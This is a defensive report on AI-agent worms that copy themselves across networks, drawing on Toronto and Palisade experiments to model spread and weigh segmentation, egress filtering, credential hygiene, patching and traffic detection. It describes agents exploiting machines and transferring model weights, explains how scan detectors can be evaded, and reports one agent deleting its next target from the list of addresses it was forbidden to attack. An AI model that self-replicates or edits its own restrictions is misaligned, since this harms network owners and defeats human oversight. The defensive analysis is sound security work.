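The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network. In the equation without removal, growing from one machine to half of 33 takes five doublings, which suggests a doubling time of about a day. To contain a worm growing at that rate, defenders would have to remove it from infected machines in at most 1.4 days on average.

The Palisade agent was faster, and Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If the number of copies doubled every hour, defenders would have to remove machines within about 1.4 hours. This doubling rate is more an upper limit than a forecast, because most attempts with open-weight models failed and the researchers had made spreading easier. The researchers think the main bottleneck on the open internet would probably be finding reachable, exploitable servers with GPUs. The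 hourly figure is therefore most relevant to networks with many such servers, such as a university computing cluster.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | Average removal time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, first minutes | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Palisade agent, if every copy made another each hour | 1 hour | 1.4 hours |
| Toronto worm, inferred from its halfway point | about 1 day | 1.4 days |
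| Worked example above | 2 days | 2.9 days |

Nobody measured a doubling time for either AI agent. Those two rows are conversions, useful mainly for showing the order of magnitude.

Even so, they allow human responders far more time than Slammer did, though responders may not use it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which found that organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If defenders remove infected machines at a steady rate, they must remove half of them within one doubling time to contain the worm. A median of 10 days would therefore contain only a worm that took longer than 10 days to double. In practice, the first detection prompts a search for other infections, so defenders should find later ones sooner. But by day 10, the Toronto worm would already have spread across most of its network.

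A slow worm may also take longer to notice. Slammer knocked whole sites offline, so administrators knew within minutes that something was wrong. The Toronto worm made about 1,000 exploitation attempts across its 15 runs, or an average of one every two and a half hours in each run. That pace gives defenders a long time to respond, but they may miss so little activity on a busy network.

### Where the exponential model misleads

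The one-day doubling time assumes exponential growth, but Guan and colleagues describe the Toronto worm's spread as linear at first, then slowing as the remaining targets became fewer and more difficult. Assuming exponential growth can therefore make the estimate of response time too long or too short.

The exponential curve underestimates the early spread. Fitted to the same halfway point, it predicts three or four infected machines after two days, whereas a straight line predicts about seven. For a large network, the exponential curve probably overestimates the spread. A worm that doubled daily would infect half of a 1,000-machine network in about ten days, but one that kept adding about three machines a day, as this worm did in its first five days, would need more than five months.

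The shared GPU pool probably explains much of the linear growth. Its capacity did not grow with the worm, so new replicas gave the worm more places to attack from but no more capacity to plan attacks. A worm that runs the model on machines it captures would gain capacity with each suitable GPU. Its growth would depend on the number of captured machines running the model (inference hosts), not on the total number of infected machines, and could become exponential on a network with many GPUs. Defenders who count infections should therefore count inference hosts separately.

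Suppose a worm grows linearly, adding three machines a day from a fixed supply of inference, and defenders clean each one after three days on average. The number of infected machines settles at about nine. Faster cleaning lowers that number, but there is no cleaning speed above which the outbreak dies out by itself, because the worm keeps adding three machines a day as long as one replica survives with access to the model. Cutting off that access therefore helps more than any increase in cleaning speed.

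The equation also treats all machines as equally easy to infect. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on one Toronto machine and in 1 of 54 on another. A worm like this infects the weak machines quickly and then appears to stall, so a falling infection rate may only mean that it has reached the harder targets. Defenders should count the slowdown as evidence that their response is working only if they can point to the machines they removed.

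Finally, b can change suddenly. In one run, which they excluded from their results, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the network's administrator credentials with the worm. The worm found the credentials, shared them among its replicas and spread much faster. At 80 hours the researchers stopped every replica except one they had missed, which used the same credentials to start a second wave. The leak was an error in the experiment, but real worms can find administrator passwords too. If an attacker may hold credentials that work across the network, defenders should change them first and discard any estimate based on the earlier growth rate.

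### The speed of inference as a limit

An agent makes hundreds of model calls per target. The time they take depends on how much text the model has to generate and how fast the hardware generates it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 60,000 tokens, for instance 300 calls with answers of 200 tokens each. The 15 linked TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's test produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, they would need about 154,000 seconds, or about 43 hours, to attack one machine.

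Reaching that speed required all 15 boxes, so a worm that ran only on such devices would need to infect 15 more before it could run a second copy of the model. Even if every attack succeeded, the number of infected boxes would double only every 18 or 19 days. Removing infected boxes within 27 days on average would contain the worm. That is a modest target for a company, but perhaps not for households that never check their TV boxes.

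A large botnet could still be dangerous at this speed. If each attack takes 43 hours, the 133,000 such groups that the Kimwolf network could have formed would together make about 75,000 attacks a day. Slow inference gives defenders time while an outbreak is small, but it protects them far less if an attacker already controls millions of devices.

The same attack would take less than an hour on a data-centre GPU. In *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), one NVIDIA H100 running a 32-billion-weight model generated about 370 tokens a second across 16 simultaneous requests, or about 23 tokens a second for each request. At that rate, generating 60,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. The GPU could work on 16 targets at once, so it would finish an attack every 2.7 minutes on average.

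The Toronto worm was far slower than that. With roughly ten queries running at once on powerful GPUs, it completed one attempt every two and a half hours. Its model and hardware were different, but not by enough to explain the gap. Either each attempt used many times more than 60,000 tokens, or the worm spent most of its time on other things, such as waiting for scans and commands to finish. If the token count explains the gap, the 43-hour estimate for the TV boxes is also too low. Reading long prompts, which the calculation leaves out, would slow them further.

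### What faster hardware and better models would change

The infection rate is roughly the number of attacks an infected machine can complete in a day, multiplied by the share that succeed. Faster hardware raises the number of attacks. Better models can raise both the number and the share that succeed, because they need fewer calls to finish an attack and make fewer mistakes.

Small models still have much room to improve at reasoning through an attack. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model, running on ordinary hardware, against a deliberately vulnerable machine. The study did not build a worm or test copying. Ordinary software scanned the target, ranked its services and blocked obviously wrong commands, while the model chose what to try. The model gained full control through some services but completed only 10.9% of the tasks, because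 it invented commands, misread output and repeated actions that had already failed. The system otherwise had what it needed to run an attack from start to finish, so the researchers identify the model's reasoning as the remaining barrier, which they expect to improve fastest.

In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in about nine months. If an open-weight model improved as much, with everything else equal, b would be 13 times as large and the doubling time would be one-thirteenth as long. A worm that doubled every two days would then double in under four hours.

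Other limits would slow a worm before it spread nearly as fast as Slammer. A full replica has to transfer its weights, and 54 GB takes at least 72 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Air and colleagues found that transfer timeouts were a common reason for runs to fail after the break-in. Compression shortens the transfer, and light replicas avoid it. Scans and logins also take time however fast the model runs, and a worm cannot infect more machines than are available on the network.

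Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as hardware and models become more efficient. A response plan should therefore allow for faster spread than was measured in 2026. If the Toronto worm's inferred doubling time fell from a day to a tenth of a day, defenders would have to remove infected machines within about three and a half hours on average, including at night and on weekends. Few organisations could do that by hand, so some machines would have to be isolated automatically. The alternative is to lower b in advance by reducing the number of machines that each infected one can reach.

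## Limiting what an infected machine can reach

An agent has to reach a machine before it can attack it, and it needs a model to plan the attack. Measures that block either one are effective regardless of which flaw the agent finds, even if nobody has published it. Patching therefore comes last here, after inventorying the machines that can run a model, segmenting the network, filtering egress traffic and giving each machine separate credentials. An organisation that already patches well should keep doing so, but it will probably gain more from the other four measures than from patching a little faster.

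### Machines that could run a model

An inventory shows defenders where an agent could obtain inference, the fourth stage of spread, and therefore which machines need the strictest rules. The inventory alone does not stop an agent from spreading.

Memory is the main criterion for the inventory. The worm built by Guan and colleagues uses a model that needs 80 GB of GPU memory. Their list of GPUs with enough memory includes a 96 GB workstation card as well as data-centre cards, so an inventory limited to the server room could miss a machine under an engineer's desk. A second list of machines with 16 GB or more of any kind of memory would also be useful, because these could slowly run a compressed model like the one in the Palisade chain.

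Machines with GPUs may also be easy to enter. Two of the five in the Toronto network ran notebook software, which lets people run code from a web browser, and both let outsiders run commands without logging in. A set-up error made one of the five impossible to attack in ten runs, which left 65 opportunities to take over a GPU machine. The worm succeeded 56 times. If no machine was counted twice in the same run, that is a success rate of 86%, compared with 70% across the whole network. The researchers chose the flaws, so the rate is weak evidence about GPU machines elsewhere, but notebook software that requires no login is worth looking for first on shared research servers.

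The running cost is low, since most asset-management software already records memory and graphics cards. The list usually fails because nobody registered a machine, such as a rented cloud server or a computer left over from a finished project. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (Dube, 2026) surveyed 400 American practitioners who had worked on a failed segmentation project, and about 85% agreed that they had lacked sufficient visibility into their assets. A list based on each machine's memory will also miss weak devices that could pool their memory, as the 15 TV boxes did.

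### Dividing the network

Segmentation interrupts the first stage of spread, because an agent can't attack a machine it can't connect to. It can also interfere with later stages, since a light replica needs a connection to its inference host.

In the earlier example of a worm that doubled every two days, the infection rate b was 0.35 a day and defenders had 2.9 days to remove each infected machine. Suppose segmentation halves the number of machines that an infected one can attack, and the infection rate falls in proportion. Then b drops to about 0.173 a day, and defenders have twice as long to remove each machine, 1 / 0.173 = 5.8 days.

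The assumption that spread slows in proportion to the number of reachable machines suits a worm like Code Red, which tried addresses at random and would have wasted half its attempts if half the machines were blocked. It may not suit an agent that spends hours on each target and picks only targets it can reach. If such an agent could reach 1,000 machines and can now reach 500, it may attack at the same pace for days before it runs short of targets. Small segments work better against it. If every segment holds 20 machines and nothing connects the segments, even a very capable agent can infect only the 20 machines in its own segment.

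*How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes measuring segmentation by S, the share of all pairs of machines that the network's rules prevent from communicating directly. S ranges from 0 for a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, to 1 for a fully disconnected one. In a network of n machines, the average machine can directly reach (n − 1)(1 − S) others. With 1,000 machines, that is about 699 when S is 0.3 and 400 when S is 0.6.

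Testing every pair is impractical, but defenders can estimate S from a random sample. They try several kinds of connection between each pair and count the pair as connected if any of them works. Estimating S within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at least 1.96² / (4 × 0.1²) = 96.04 pairs, so 97, whatever the size of the network. Estimating it within 5 points takes 385 pairs.

A network can have a good score and still let a worm spread widely, because S covers only direct connections. If 1,000 machines are split into ten groups of 100, with free communication inside each group and none between groups, S is about 0.90, and a worm that starts in one group can infect at most 100 machines. If the same number of permitted connections is scattered at random, S is unchanged, but a worm can reach practically every machine in two or three hops. Defenders therefore also need to trace where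 chains of permitted connections lead, especially through file servers and login servers that every segment uses.

Evidence on how much segmentation helps is limited, even though it is widely recommended. Dube reviews one experiment in which firewalls between zones reduced an attacker's successful moves between machines, and another in which fine-grained segmentation added minimal delay and lost no data. Neither experiment involved an AI agent, and the Toronto team did not run their worm on a segmented network for comparison.

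### Why segmentation projects stall

Most of the cost of segmentation is labour. Somebody has to work out which connections each application needs, write the rules, and revise them whenever an application changes. An industry survey cited by Dube found that only a third of respondents had fully implemented both coarse and fine segmentation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes smaller firms' networks as often flat, with open internal access.

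In Dube's own survey, about 85% of respondents said that fear of outages had limited how far they could go, and about as many blamed the manual effort of maintaining the rules. This is weak evidence of which cause matters most, because half the respondents agreed with nearly every explanation listed. The survey also covered only failed projects, so it gives no failure rate. More usefully, it found that half of the projects with the broadest failures included a campus network, with its many buildings and kinds of device, compared with 21% of those that failed mainly over maintenance effort and outage fears. That is a reason to begin with a small group of servers, such as the GPU machines in the inventory.

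Dube analysed traffic that sensors had recorded over several days on company networks. In the densest network, with 1,447 machines, only about 10% of pairs of machines had communicated, and in most of the others the figure was well below 5%. If these networks were flat, their owners could block about 90% or more of the possible connections without affecting any traffic the sensors recorded. But the fear of outages has a real basis, because the sensors would have missed rarely used connections, such as disaster-recovery routes, and a rule based on the recording would block those too.

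Even a well-written access rule usually applies to a whole machine, so the agent's software can use any connection that a legitimate program on that machine needs. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) proposes granting network access to individual processes instead and having the network's switches enforce those permissions.

### Connections that come and go

A second problem with rarely used connections is that a defender may not know they exist. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) works out how much a single inspection can miss when connections change over time.

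His smallest example has four machines, and the defender wants to keep machines 0 and 1 apart from machines 2 and 3. At even steps, the open connections are 0–1 and 2–3. At odd steps, they are 0–2 and 1–3. If the defender inspects the network at an even step, they find no connection between the two pairs and block nothing. A worm on machine 0 can then move to machine 1 during an even step and to machine 3 during the next step.

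In the general case, A connections between the two halves are always open, and another R are open in only one of every T time slots. Takashita proves four things about this arrangement by counting:

- An inspection at a random moment usually shows only A connections, but permanent separation means blocking A + R.
- A defender who watches for w consecutive slots and blocks everything seen will catch the R connections with probability w/T.
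- A defender who knows the timetable can block the R connections only while they are open, which takes A + R/T blocks on average.
- If that defender's clock is off by even one slot, the blocks come at the wrong time and the worm gets through.

In a simulated network of 16,384 machines built to change in this way, a typical inspection showed only 2 connections between the halves, but fully separating them required blocking 8,194 connections.

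A backup server that connects to every segment for one hour each night fits the pattern, with T equal to 24. A one-hour check at a random time would miss those connections 23 times out of 24, and watching for half a day would catch them only half the time. An agent that stays on a machine for a week will be there for them every night. Dube's 97 connection tests could also miss such connections if somebody runs them all in one afternoon.

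The proofs are sound, though Takashita says none is deep. They depend on a regular timetable, a fixed division of the network, and a worm that can cross any connection while it is open. He relaxed the last condition in a simulation where each attempt had a 25% chance of success. The worm then took 68 steps to capture the network instead of 14, because after a failure it had to wait for the connection to reopen. The Toronto worm failed in more than half of its exploitation attempts, so brief openings would probably slow it too, but they would not stop a worm that keeps trying.

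Takashita didn't measure any ordinary companies, so the size of the gap there is unclear. He measured connections between the large networks that make up the internet, and found that the number to block over two years was only 1.5 to 2 times the number an inspection would find on a typical day. The much larger gap in his simulation therefore comes from a design that deliberately rotates its connections. He also built all the test systems himself, and nobody else has yet tried to refute his argument.

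Defenders should determine what an infected machine can reach by reading the rules, including those for scheduled and temporary connections, and treat every permitted connection as open. This takes little effort. In a test that supports this approach, Takashita planted eight forbidden routes through a trading application. A search for banned names found two of them, while a check that traced every possible path found all eight.

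### Refusing outbound connections by default

Default-deny egress filtering blocks every outbound connection except those on an approved list. It interrupts the third and fourth stages of spread, because an agent may need to download software for its new copy and a light replica may need to query a model outside the network.

Blocking outbound connections stops a light replica, which has to query a model on another machine, if no machine on the network can run that model. If one can, the agent may take over that machine and no longer need outside connections. In that case, defenders also need internal rules that let only a few machines connect to it.

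Guan and colleagues in Toronto relied on default-deny filtering to keep their worm in the laboratory. They ran the filter on the systems that hosted the virtual machines, which the worm could not access. The worm's code also contained a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, but the researchers several times saw the agent delete its next target's address from the list. An agent with administrator rights can likewise change the rules of a firewall that runs on the infected machine. The filter should therefore run on a separate device, and its administrator password should not be stored on any machine behind it.

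The laboratory's firewall allowed web traffic only to a server that supplied files the team had approved in advance. A default-deny firewall that instead allows web browsing to any address still leaves the agent a way out.

Cameras, printers and database servers need few or no outside connections, so their approved lists are short. The list for staff laptops is long and changes constantly, so laptops account for most of the effort. The method also tends to fail on laptops, because people add exceptions to get their work done and nobody removes them. A laptop that connects from home may bypass the filter. Public sites that host models could also refuse suspicious downloads, but no individual defender controls that.

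### How one administrator password undoes the rest

Giving each machine separate credentials interrupts the second stage, gaining access. An agent that steals an administrator password shared by all machines can log in to every one it can reach without having to find a flaw, whereas a password unique to one machine gives it control of only that machine.

In the segmented example, the time allowed for removal was 5.8 days. Suppose the worm's attacks had been succeeding 44% of the time, the Toronto worm's exploitation rate, and that a stolen password raises the success rate to nearly 100%. The infection rate then rises from 0.173 to about 0.39 a day, and the time allowed falls to 2.5 days, less than before segmentation. Logging in is also much faster than attacking. If each infection takes a tenth as long, the infection rate rises to about 3.9 a day and defenders have roughly six hours. The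 password may also reopen the half of the network that segmentation closed off, because administrators need to reach every segment and the rules often let them.

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a hijacked update to Ukrainian tax software and caused more than $10 billion in damage across more than 80 global companies, according to Saïd Business School's *Three steps businesses can take to boost their resilience to cyberattack*. It spread by a few fixed methods and used no language model. The shipping company Maersk was among the victims, and its technology chief, Adam Banks, described the attack in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*.

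NotPetya tried the same flaw as WannaCry, which Maersk had patched, and then turned to stealing credentials. The day before, an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged in to the server that ran the tax software, and the malware took the credential that login left behind. According to Banks, it infected 55,000 client computers in seven minutes and "basically ran out of things to infect". Growing from one machine to 55,000 in that time takes almost 16 doublings, or one every 27 seconds. To contain it by removing infected machines, defenders would have had to isolate each one in under 40 seconds.

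Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that the company had around 65,000 user devices, so the worm reached most of them. The server figures are less reliable because Banks said 7,000 servers were infected but also gave a total of 6,200. The attack cost Maersk $350 million in lost revenue. Privacy International's *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya* reports that the company took ten days to rebuild its network, that poor segmentation had let NotPetya spread, and that security staff had requested improvements in 2016.

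Banks had previously worked at a payments company where nobody held permanent administrator rights. Employees requested them for a particular job and lost them after a limited period. He guessed that NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines at Maersk if the company had used the same system. He made this guess after the attack, in support of a policy he favoured, and it could be far off. But even if the true number were ten times higher, the policy would have spared more than 90% of the client computers.

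Unique passwords on individual machines would not have been enough here, because the stolen account was designed to work on every machine. Such accounts should log in only to a few well-protected management machines, and the other machines should accept administrative connections only from those. A credential stolen from the tax server would then have been of little use on that server.

These limits slow administrators down, since they have to request access and wait for it, sometimes in the middle of an emergency. Organisations also need a central store for all the separate passwords, and an agent that gets into the store can take every one of them. The most common failure is probably that people take shortcuts, such as setting one password on fifty identical devices or using a powerful account for a routine check.

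### What patching can still do

Patching also interrupts the second stage, but only for published flaws that have a fix. Guan and colleagues list the intended first way into each of their 33 machines, which gives an idea of how much patching leaves uncovered.

| First way in | Machines | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Published software flaw | 10 | Patching |
| Password or other login | 10 | Separate, strong credentials |
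| Misconfiguration or coding error | 13 | Correcting the settings or the code |

Patching everything would have closed the first way into 10 machines. On five others, the worm needed a published flaw only to gain full control, and a worm can often copy itself without full control. Logins reused from elsewhere were the first way into five machines and the route to full control on three more.

The researchers chose this mix, so it is not a survey of real networks. As a rough check, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that attackers exploited software flaws in 31% of incidents and abused credentials in 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). These figures cover how attackers break in, so they don't show whether patching or protecting credentials would do more to limit an agent's later spread. That spread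 may depend more on what the agent finds inside the network, as NotPetya's did.

Organisations are also slow to install patches. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 handled flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. CyberScoop reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the analysis. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) says defenders are "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". Qualys sells patching tools and benefits from that message, but Verizon's figures clearly show that patching has become slower and less complete.

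A 43-day median is more than eight times as long as the Toronto worm took to reach half its network. Even an immediate response can come too late. Somebody published working attack code for Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw in the Toronto experiment, before most versions of Linux had a patch. The worm used this flaw to gain full control in 15 of 17 attempts.

The Toronto results give some support to the view that patching is useless against an agent that can try something else. Once the worm had identified a weakness, it exploited misconfigurations and coding errors about as often (55%) as published flaws (52%), so patching would not have left it with only weaknesses that were harder to exploit.

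Defenders can contain a worm without closing every hole. They only need to keep the infection rate below their removal rate, and patching lowers the infection rate. If patching makes 10 of 33 machines immune and the infection rate falls in proportion, the time allowed for removal in the original example rises from 2.9 days to 4.1. Adding the segmentation that halved the rate raises it to 8.3 days. Patching also still stops conventional worms.

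Patching takes testing time and occasionally causes outages, and some devices never receive patches. Teams have to choose what to patch first because, as Verizon puts it, there are "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". Machines that can run a model and servers that connect several segments should come first, because an agent gains the most from them. Where no patch exists yet, defenders can block connections to the vulnerable service until one does.

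## Finding the agent in network traffic

Even on a well-segmented network, an agent can use whatever connections remain open. Encryption hides the content of its traffic, but a sensor can still record which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent.

Defenders can look for four signals in these records: scanning for targets, the movement of model weights, inference traffic, and the timing of an agent's activity. They also need sensors inside the network, because a sensor at the internet connection misses traffic between office machines, which is how a worm mostly spreads within a company. On a segmented network, traffic between segments passes through a few firewalls or switches, so these are good places for internal sensors.

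### Scanning for targets

A worm that doesn't know which addresses are in use has to try them, and most of its attempts fail. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used these failures to tell scanners from normal visitors. Their test records whether each outside computer's first connection to each address on the network succeeds. A connection fails if nothing answers or the machine refuses it.

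The test assumes that a normal computer succeeds with probability 0.8, because it usually has a reason to contact an address, and that a scanner succeeds with probability 0.2. It keeps a running likelihood ratio: the probability of the observed results if the computer is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is normal. The ratio starts at 1 and changes with each new address:

- A failure multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
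- A success multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

The thresholds depend on the error rates that defenders will accept. To catch 99% of scanners while mislabeling about 1% of normal computers, defenders label a computer a scanner when the ratio reaches 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, and normal when it falls to 1/99. Between those values, the test continues. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64, which is too low, and a fourth raises it to 256. Each success cancels one failure, so a scanner with one successful connection is identified after five failures. On average, the test needs 5.4 addresses to identify a scanner.

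Older detectors counted connections within a fixed period. Snort, a widely used program, flagged any computer that contacted five addresses in 60 seconds, so a scanner could avoid detection by contacting addresses more slowly. The sequential test has no time limit.

Jung and colleagues tried the test on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. At the larger, which had about 6,000 machines, it caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's own system had found. It needed four addresses on average, compared with 21 for the existing system. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently normal computers (1.2%), but 29 of the 33 were web crawlers and proxies (servers that pass on other people's requests). At the smaller laboratory, it flagged none of the 96 apparently normal computers.

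These false-alarm rates are less certain than they look. Nobody knew for sure which outside computers were harmless, so the researchers classified the unknown ones by the share of their connections that failed. They acknowledge that this is nearly circular, since the test measures almost the same thing. They also left out every computer that had contacted fewer than four addresses, because the test cannot classify those.

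Still, scan detection helped in practice. The larger laboratory automatically blocked the scanners its existing system found. Attackers usually broke into a machine within hours when the blocking failed, but took days or weeks when it worked.

### Looking for scans from inside

The 2004 test judged outside computers, but once a worm is inside the network, it scans from an internal machine. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined an improved sequential test with limits on how fast a machine may open new connections. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, based a test on how fast a machine contacts new destinations. That test suits a worm like Code Red much better than an agent that works on one target for hours.

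Defenders who use the original test internally have to restart it regularly and count only addresses that the computer has not contacted before. The original test stops monitoring a computer once it reaches a verdict, and four successful connections are enough for a verdict of "normal". An office computer makes that many on its first morning, perhaps years before it is infected.

Connection attempts from internal machines also fail for harmless reasons. A laptop may try to reach printers that have moved or file servers that no longer exist, and four such failures in a row would trigger the alarm. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reworked the method for networks where machines and services come and go. Vulnerability scanners and inventory tools also scan by design, so defenders need a list of the machines that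 run them.

The Toronto worm would probably have triggered such a test soon after arriving, because Guan and colleagues designed it to begin by scanning the local network. If the 33 machines on its network had shared a block of 254 addresses, an attempt to connect to a random address in that block would have failed 87% of the time.

Later copies need to scan less because each one receives its parent's list of remaining targets. An agent that knows which machines exist can choose a few and rarely hit an empty address. If 80% of its connections succeed, the test will usually clear it after five or six connections. If it contacts only three new addresses from each machine, the test never reaches a verdict. The same thing happened with slow worms in the 2004 data, where the test left 11 of 83 web worms undecided because they had contacted too few addresses.

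An agent may find it harder to avoid scanning the services on a single machine. The Toronto worm checks them one after another once it has picked a target. The sequential test does not count these connections because they all go to one address. A separate Snort rule flagged any computer that tried 20 ports within 60 seconds, but a slower scan would not trigger that rule either.

Segmentation makes both kinds of scan easier to notice. If the rules forbid a connection, the attempt fails even when the target exists, and the firewall can log it. An agent with an accurate list of machines will still attempt forbidden connections unless it also knows which ones the rules allow.

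### Why content signatures no longer suffice

Defenders in the early 2000s also recognised worms by their content. Both laboratories' monitoring systems detected Code Red and Nimda by their signatures, fixed pieces of data that appeared in every attack. These signatures identified 106 infected outside computers during the two recorded days. They worked only when a worm found a web server and sent it the attack, so Jung and colleagues suspected that many more infected computers had gone unrecognised.

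People had to capture each worm and write its signature by hand, which was too slow for a fast outbreak. Researchers therefore built systems that wrote signatures automatically by searching traffic for the same string of bytes passing between many different machines. This pattern is rare in ordinary communication, but a worm that sends identical copies of itself always produces it.

A signature-based system has little to match when an agent composes a new attack for each target, and an encrypted transfer hides any parts of the agent's harness that stay the same. However, a signature from a captured sample takes little effort to make and may catch unmodified copies.

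### Movement of model weights

A full replica has to get a copy of the model's weights, and encryption doesn't make the file smaller. At 1 gigabit a second, a common speed for office networks, the 54 GB file from the Palisade example takes about seven minutes to transfer. At 20 megabits a second, which is closer to the speed of a slow internet connection, it takes six hours.

| Model | File size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
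|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 4 bits each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 27 billion, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion, 16 bits | 54 GB | 7.2 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122 billion, 16 bits | 244 GB | 33 minutes | 27 hours |

Defenders can detect these transfers from flow records, the summaries that many routers keep of each connection. A flow record lists the two addresses, ports, start and end times, and number of bytes. A simple test is to add up what each machine receives in a day and compare the total with that machine's usual amount. Daily totals work better than a speed threshold, because 54 GB spread evenly over 24 hours needs only 5 megabits a second. The total should cover all senders, in case parts of the file come from different machines.

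The alarm also has to come early. At 1 gigabit a second, a 5 GB threshold would trigger it after 40 seconds, before most of a 54 GB file had been sent. If the transfer only appears in a report read the next morning, the replica may already have been running all night.

On a machine that has never run a model, a download of software that serves models to other programs is much more suspicious just before or after a very large file than the file alone. Air and colleagues provide the best evidence that an agent would leave these signs, because their agents had to install vLLM, one such program, as well as move the weights. Nobody has measured how reliably this test would catch an agent.

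Backups, disk images, system updates and video files are as large as an agent's weights. The direction of the transfer helps distinguish some of them, because backups usually go from many machines to one server, while a copy of the agent goes to a machine that may rarely receive much data. Restoring a machine from a backup looks the same as a weight transfer, but somebody in the organisation should know about the restore.

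The method is weakest on GPU servers, the machines most useful to a full replica. People who work on them download models all the time, so another 54 GB may not stand out. An organisation can require all models to come from one internal store, so that any other large transfer into a GPU server needs an explanation. This rule will annoy researchers who want to try a new model the day it comes out, and they will look for ways around it.

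None of this detects a light replica, because it receives no weights.

### Inference traffic

A light replica has to query its inference host hundreds of times for each target. If an attack takes 60,000 tokens of answers, as in the earlier example, and a token averages about four and a half characters, the answers total roughly 270 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The prompts and the packaging around each message add to this, but the traffic would still be too small to trigger an alarm for large transfers, so defenders have to recognise its pattern instead.

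Language models generate text one token at a time, and many servers send each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready, so the reply travels as a long run of small packets. Standard encryption adds a roughly fixed number of bytes to each message, so longer pieces of text still make longer packets. The gaps between packets also still reflect the model's speed.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted conversations with 28 commercially hosted models and trained classifiers to distinguish 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. Their score for the classifiers combined precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The score was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Three ways of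 disguising the traffic, which vendors could use to protect customers' privacy, lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the main comparison.

All of those models ran on vendors' servers. Two other studies tested models that the researchers ran themselves, a setup closer to that of an inference host.

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured the gaps between tokens from 16 open-weight models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, running on a PC with a consumer graphics card. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest model to 9.9 for the largest. Sending the replies across a local network added less than a millisecond to the average gap, so the differences between models remained recognisable. Over the internet between Qatar and Sweden, network delays obscured those differences. A trained classifier could still identify most of the models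 with an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) above 0.85, but closely related models scored only 0.6 to 0.7.

In tests that also covered ten commercial models, the classifier's F1 score was 85% on a different day, 74% on a different network and 71% through a VPN, a service that reroutes encrypted traffic. A classifier's performance therefore depends partly on the network a defender trains it on.

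For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The most useful feature was the pattern of bursts, meaning uninterrupted runs of packets in one direction. In a more detailed analysis, burst features alone gave 94% accuracy, timing alone 67% and total volume alone 30%. Accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when the researchers reworded the prompts.

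These results are good evidence that local inference has a recognisable pattern and that encryption doesn't remove it. They don't show how often a classifier would detect an agent, because neither study on local models tested whether it could separate model traffic from ordinary traffic. Every recording came from one of the models, and a classifier that can choose only among ten models will label a video call as one of them. *Whisper Leak* did include background traffic, but that also consisted of conversations with chatbots.

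A defender's task is easier in one respect, since it doesn't matter which model the agent uses. In most offices, no workstation has reason to answer model queries from another. A defender can look for two machines that keep exchanging traffic that looks like inference, then check whether the one that replies is an approved model server. Remote logins, chat programs and monitoring tools also send many small packets, and nobody has measured how often they would cause false alarms.

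Connections to the outside are harder to judge. Staff who use an AI assistant produce real inference traffic, so defenders can't distinguish them from an agent by the traffic pattern alone. They also have to consider the destination, which can be hard to identify. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without permission, explains that many AI services share their addresses with unrelated websites, and others sit behind relays whose names don't identify the service. An unknown address deserves more suspicion than an approved vendor's, but a large company's traffic will include many unknown addresses.

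The pattern may also be much weaker than in the experiments. Streaming a reply in pieces mainly helps human readers, and an agent's software doesn't need it. Hardware also changes the timing. The models in Alhazbi and colleagues' study took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, while the linked TV boxes would take more than two seconds. A fingerprint from one type of machine is therefore a poor guide to another, and defenders don't know in advance which machines the agent will capture.

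The Toronto replicas passed queries along a chain of infected machines, which gives defenders extra chances to detect them. A query from a fifth-generation replica crosses five links between infected machines, and a sensor on any of them could record it. Following similar traffic from machine to machine could then reveal the whole chain.

Full replicas become visible here only when light replicas start to query them.

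### The rhythm of an agent's work

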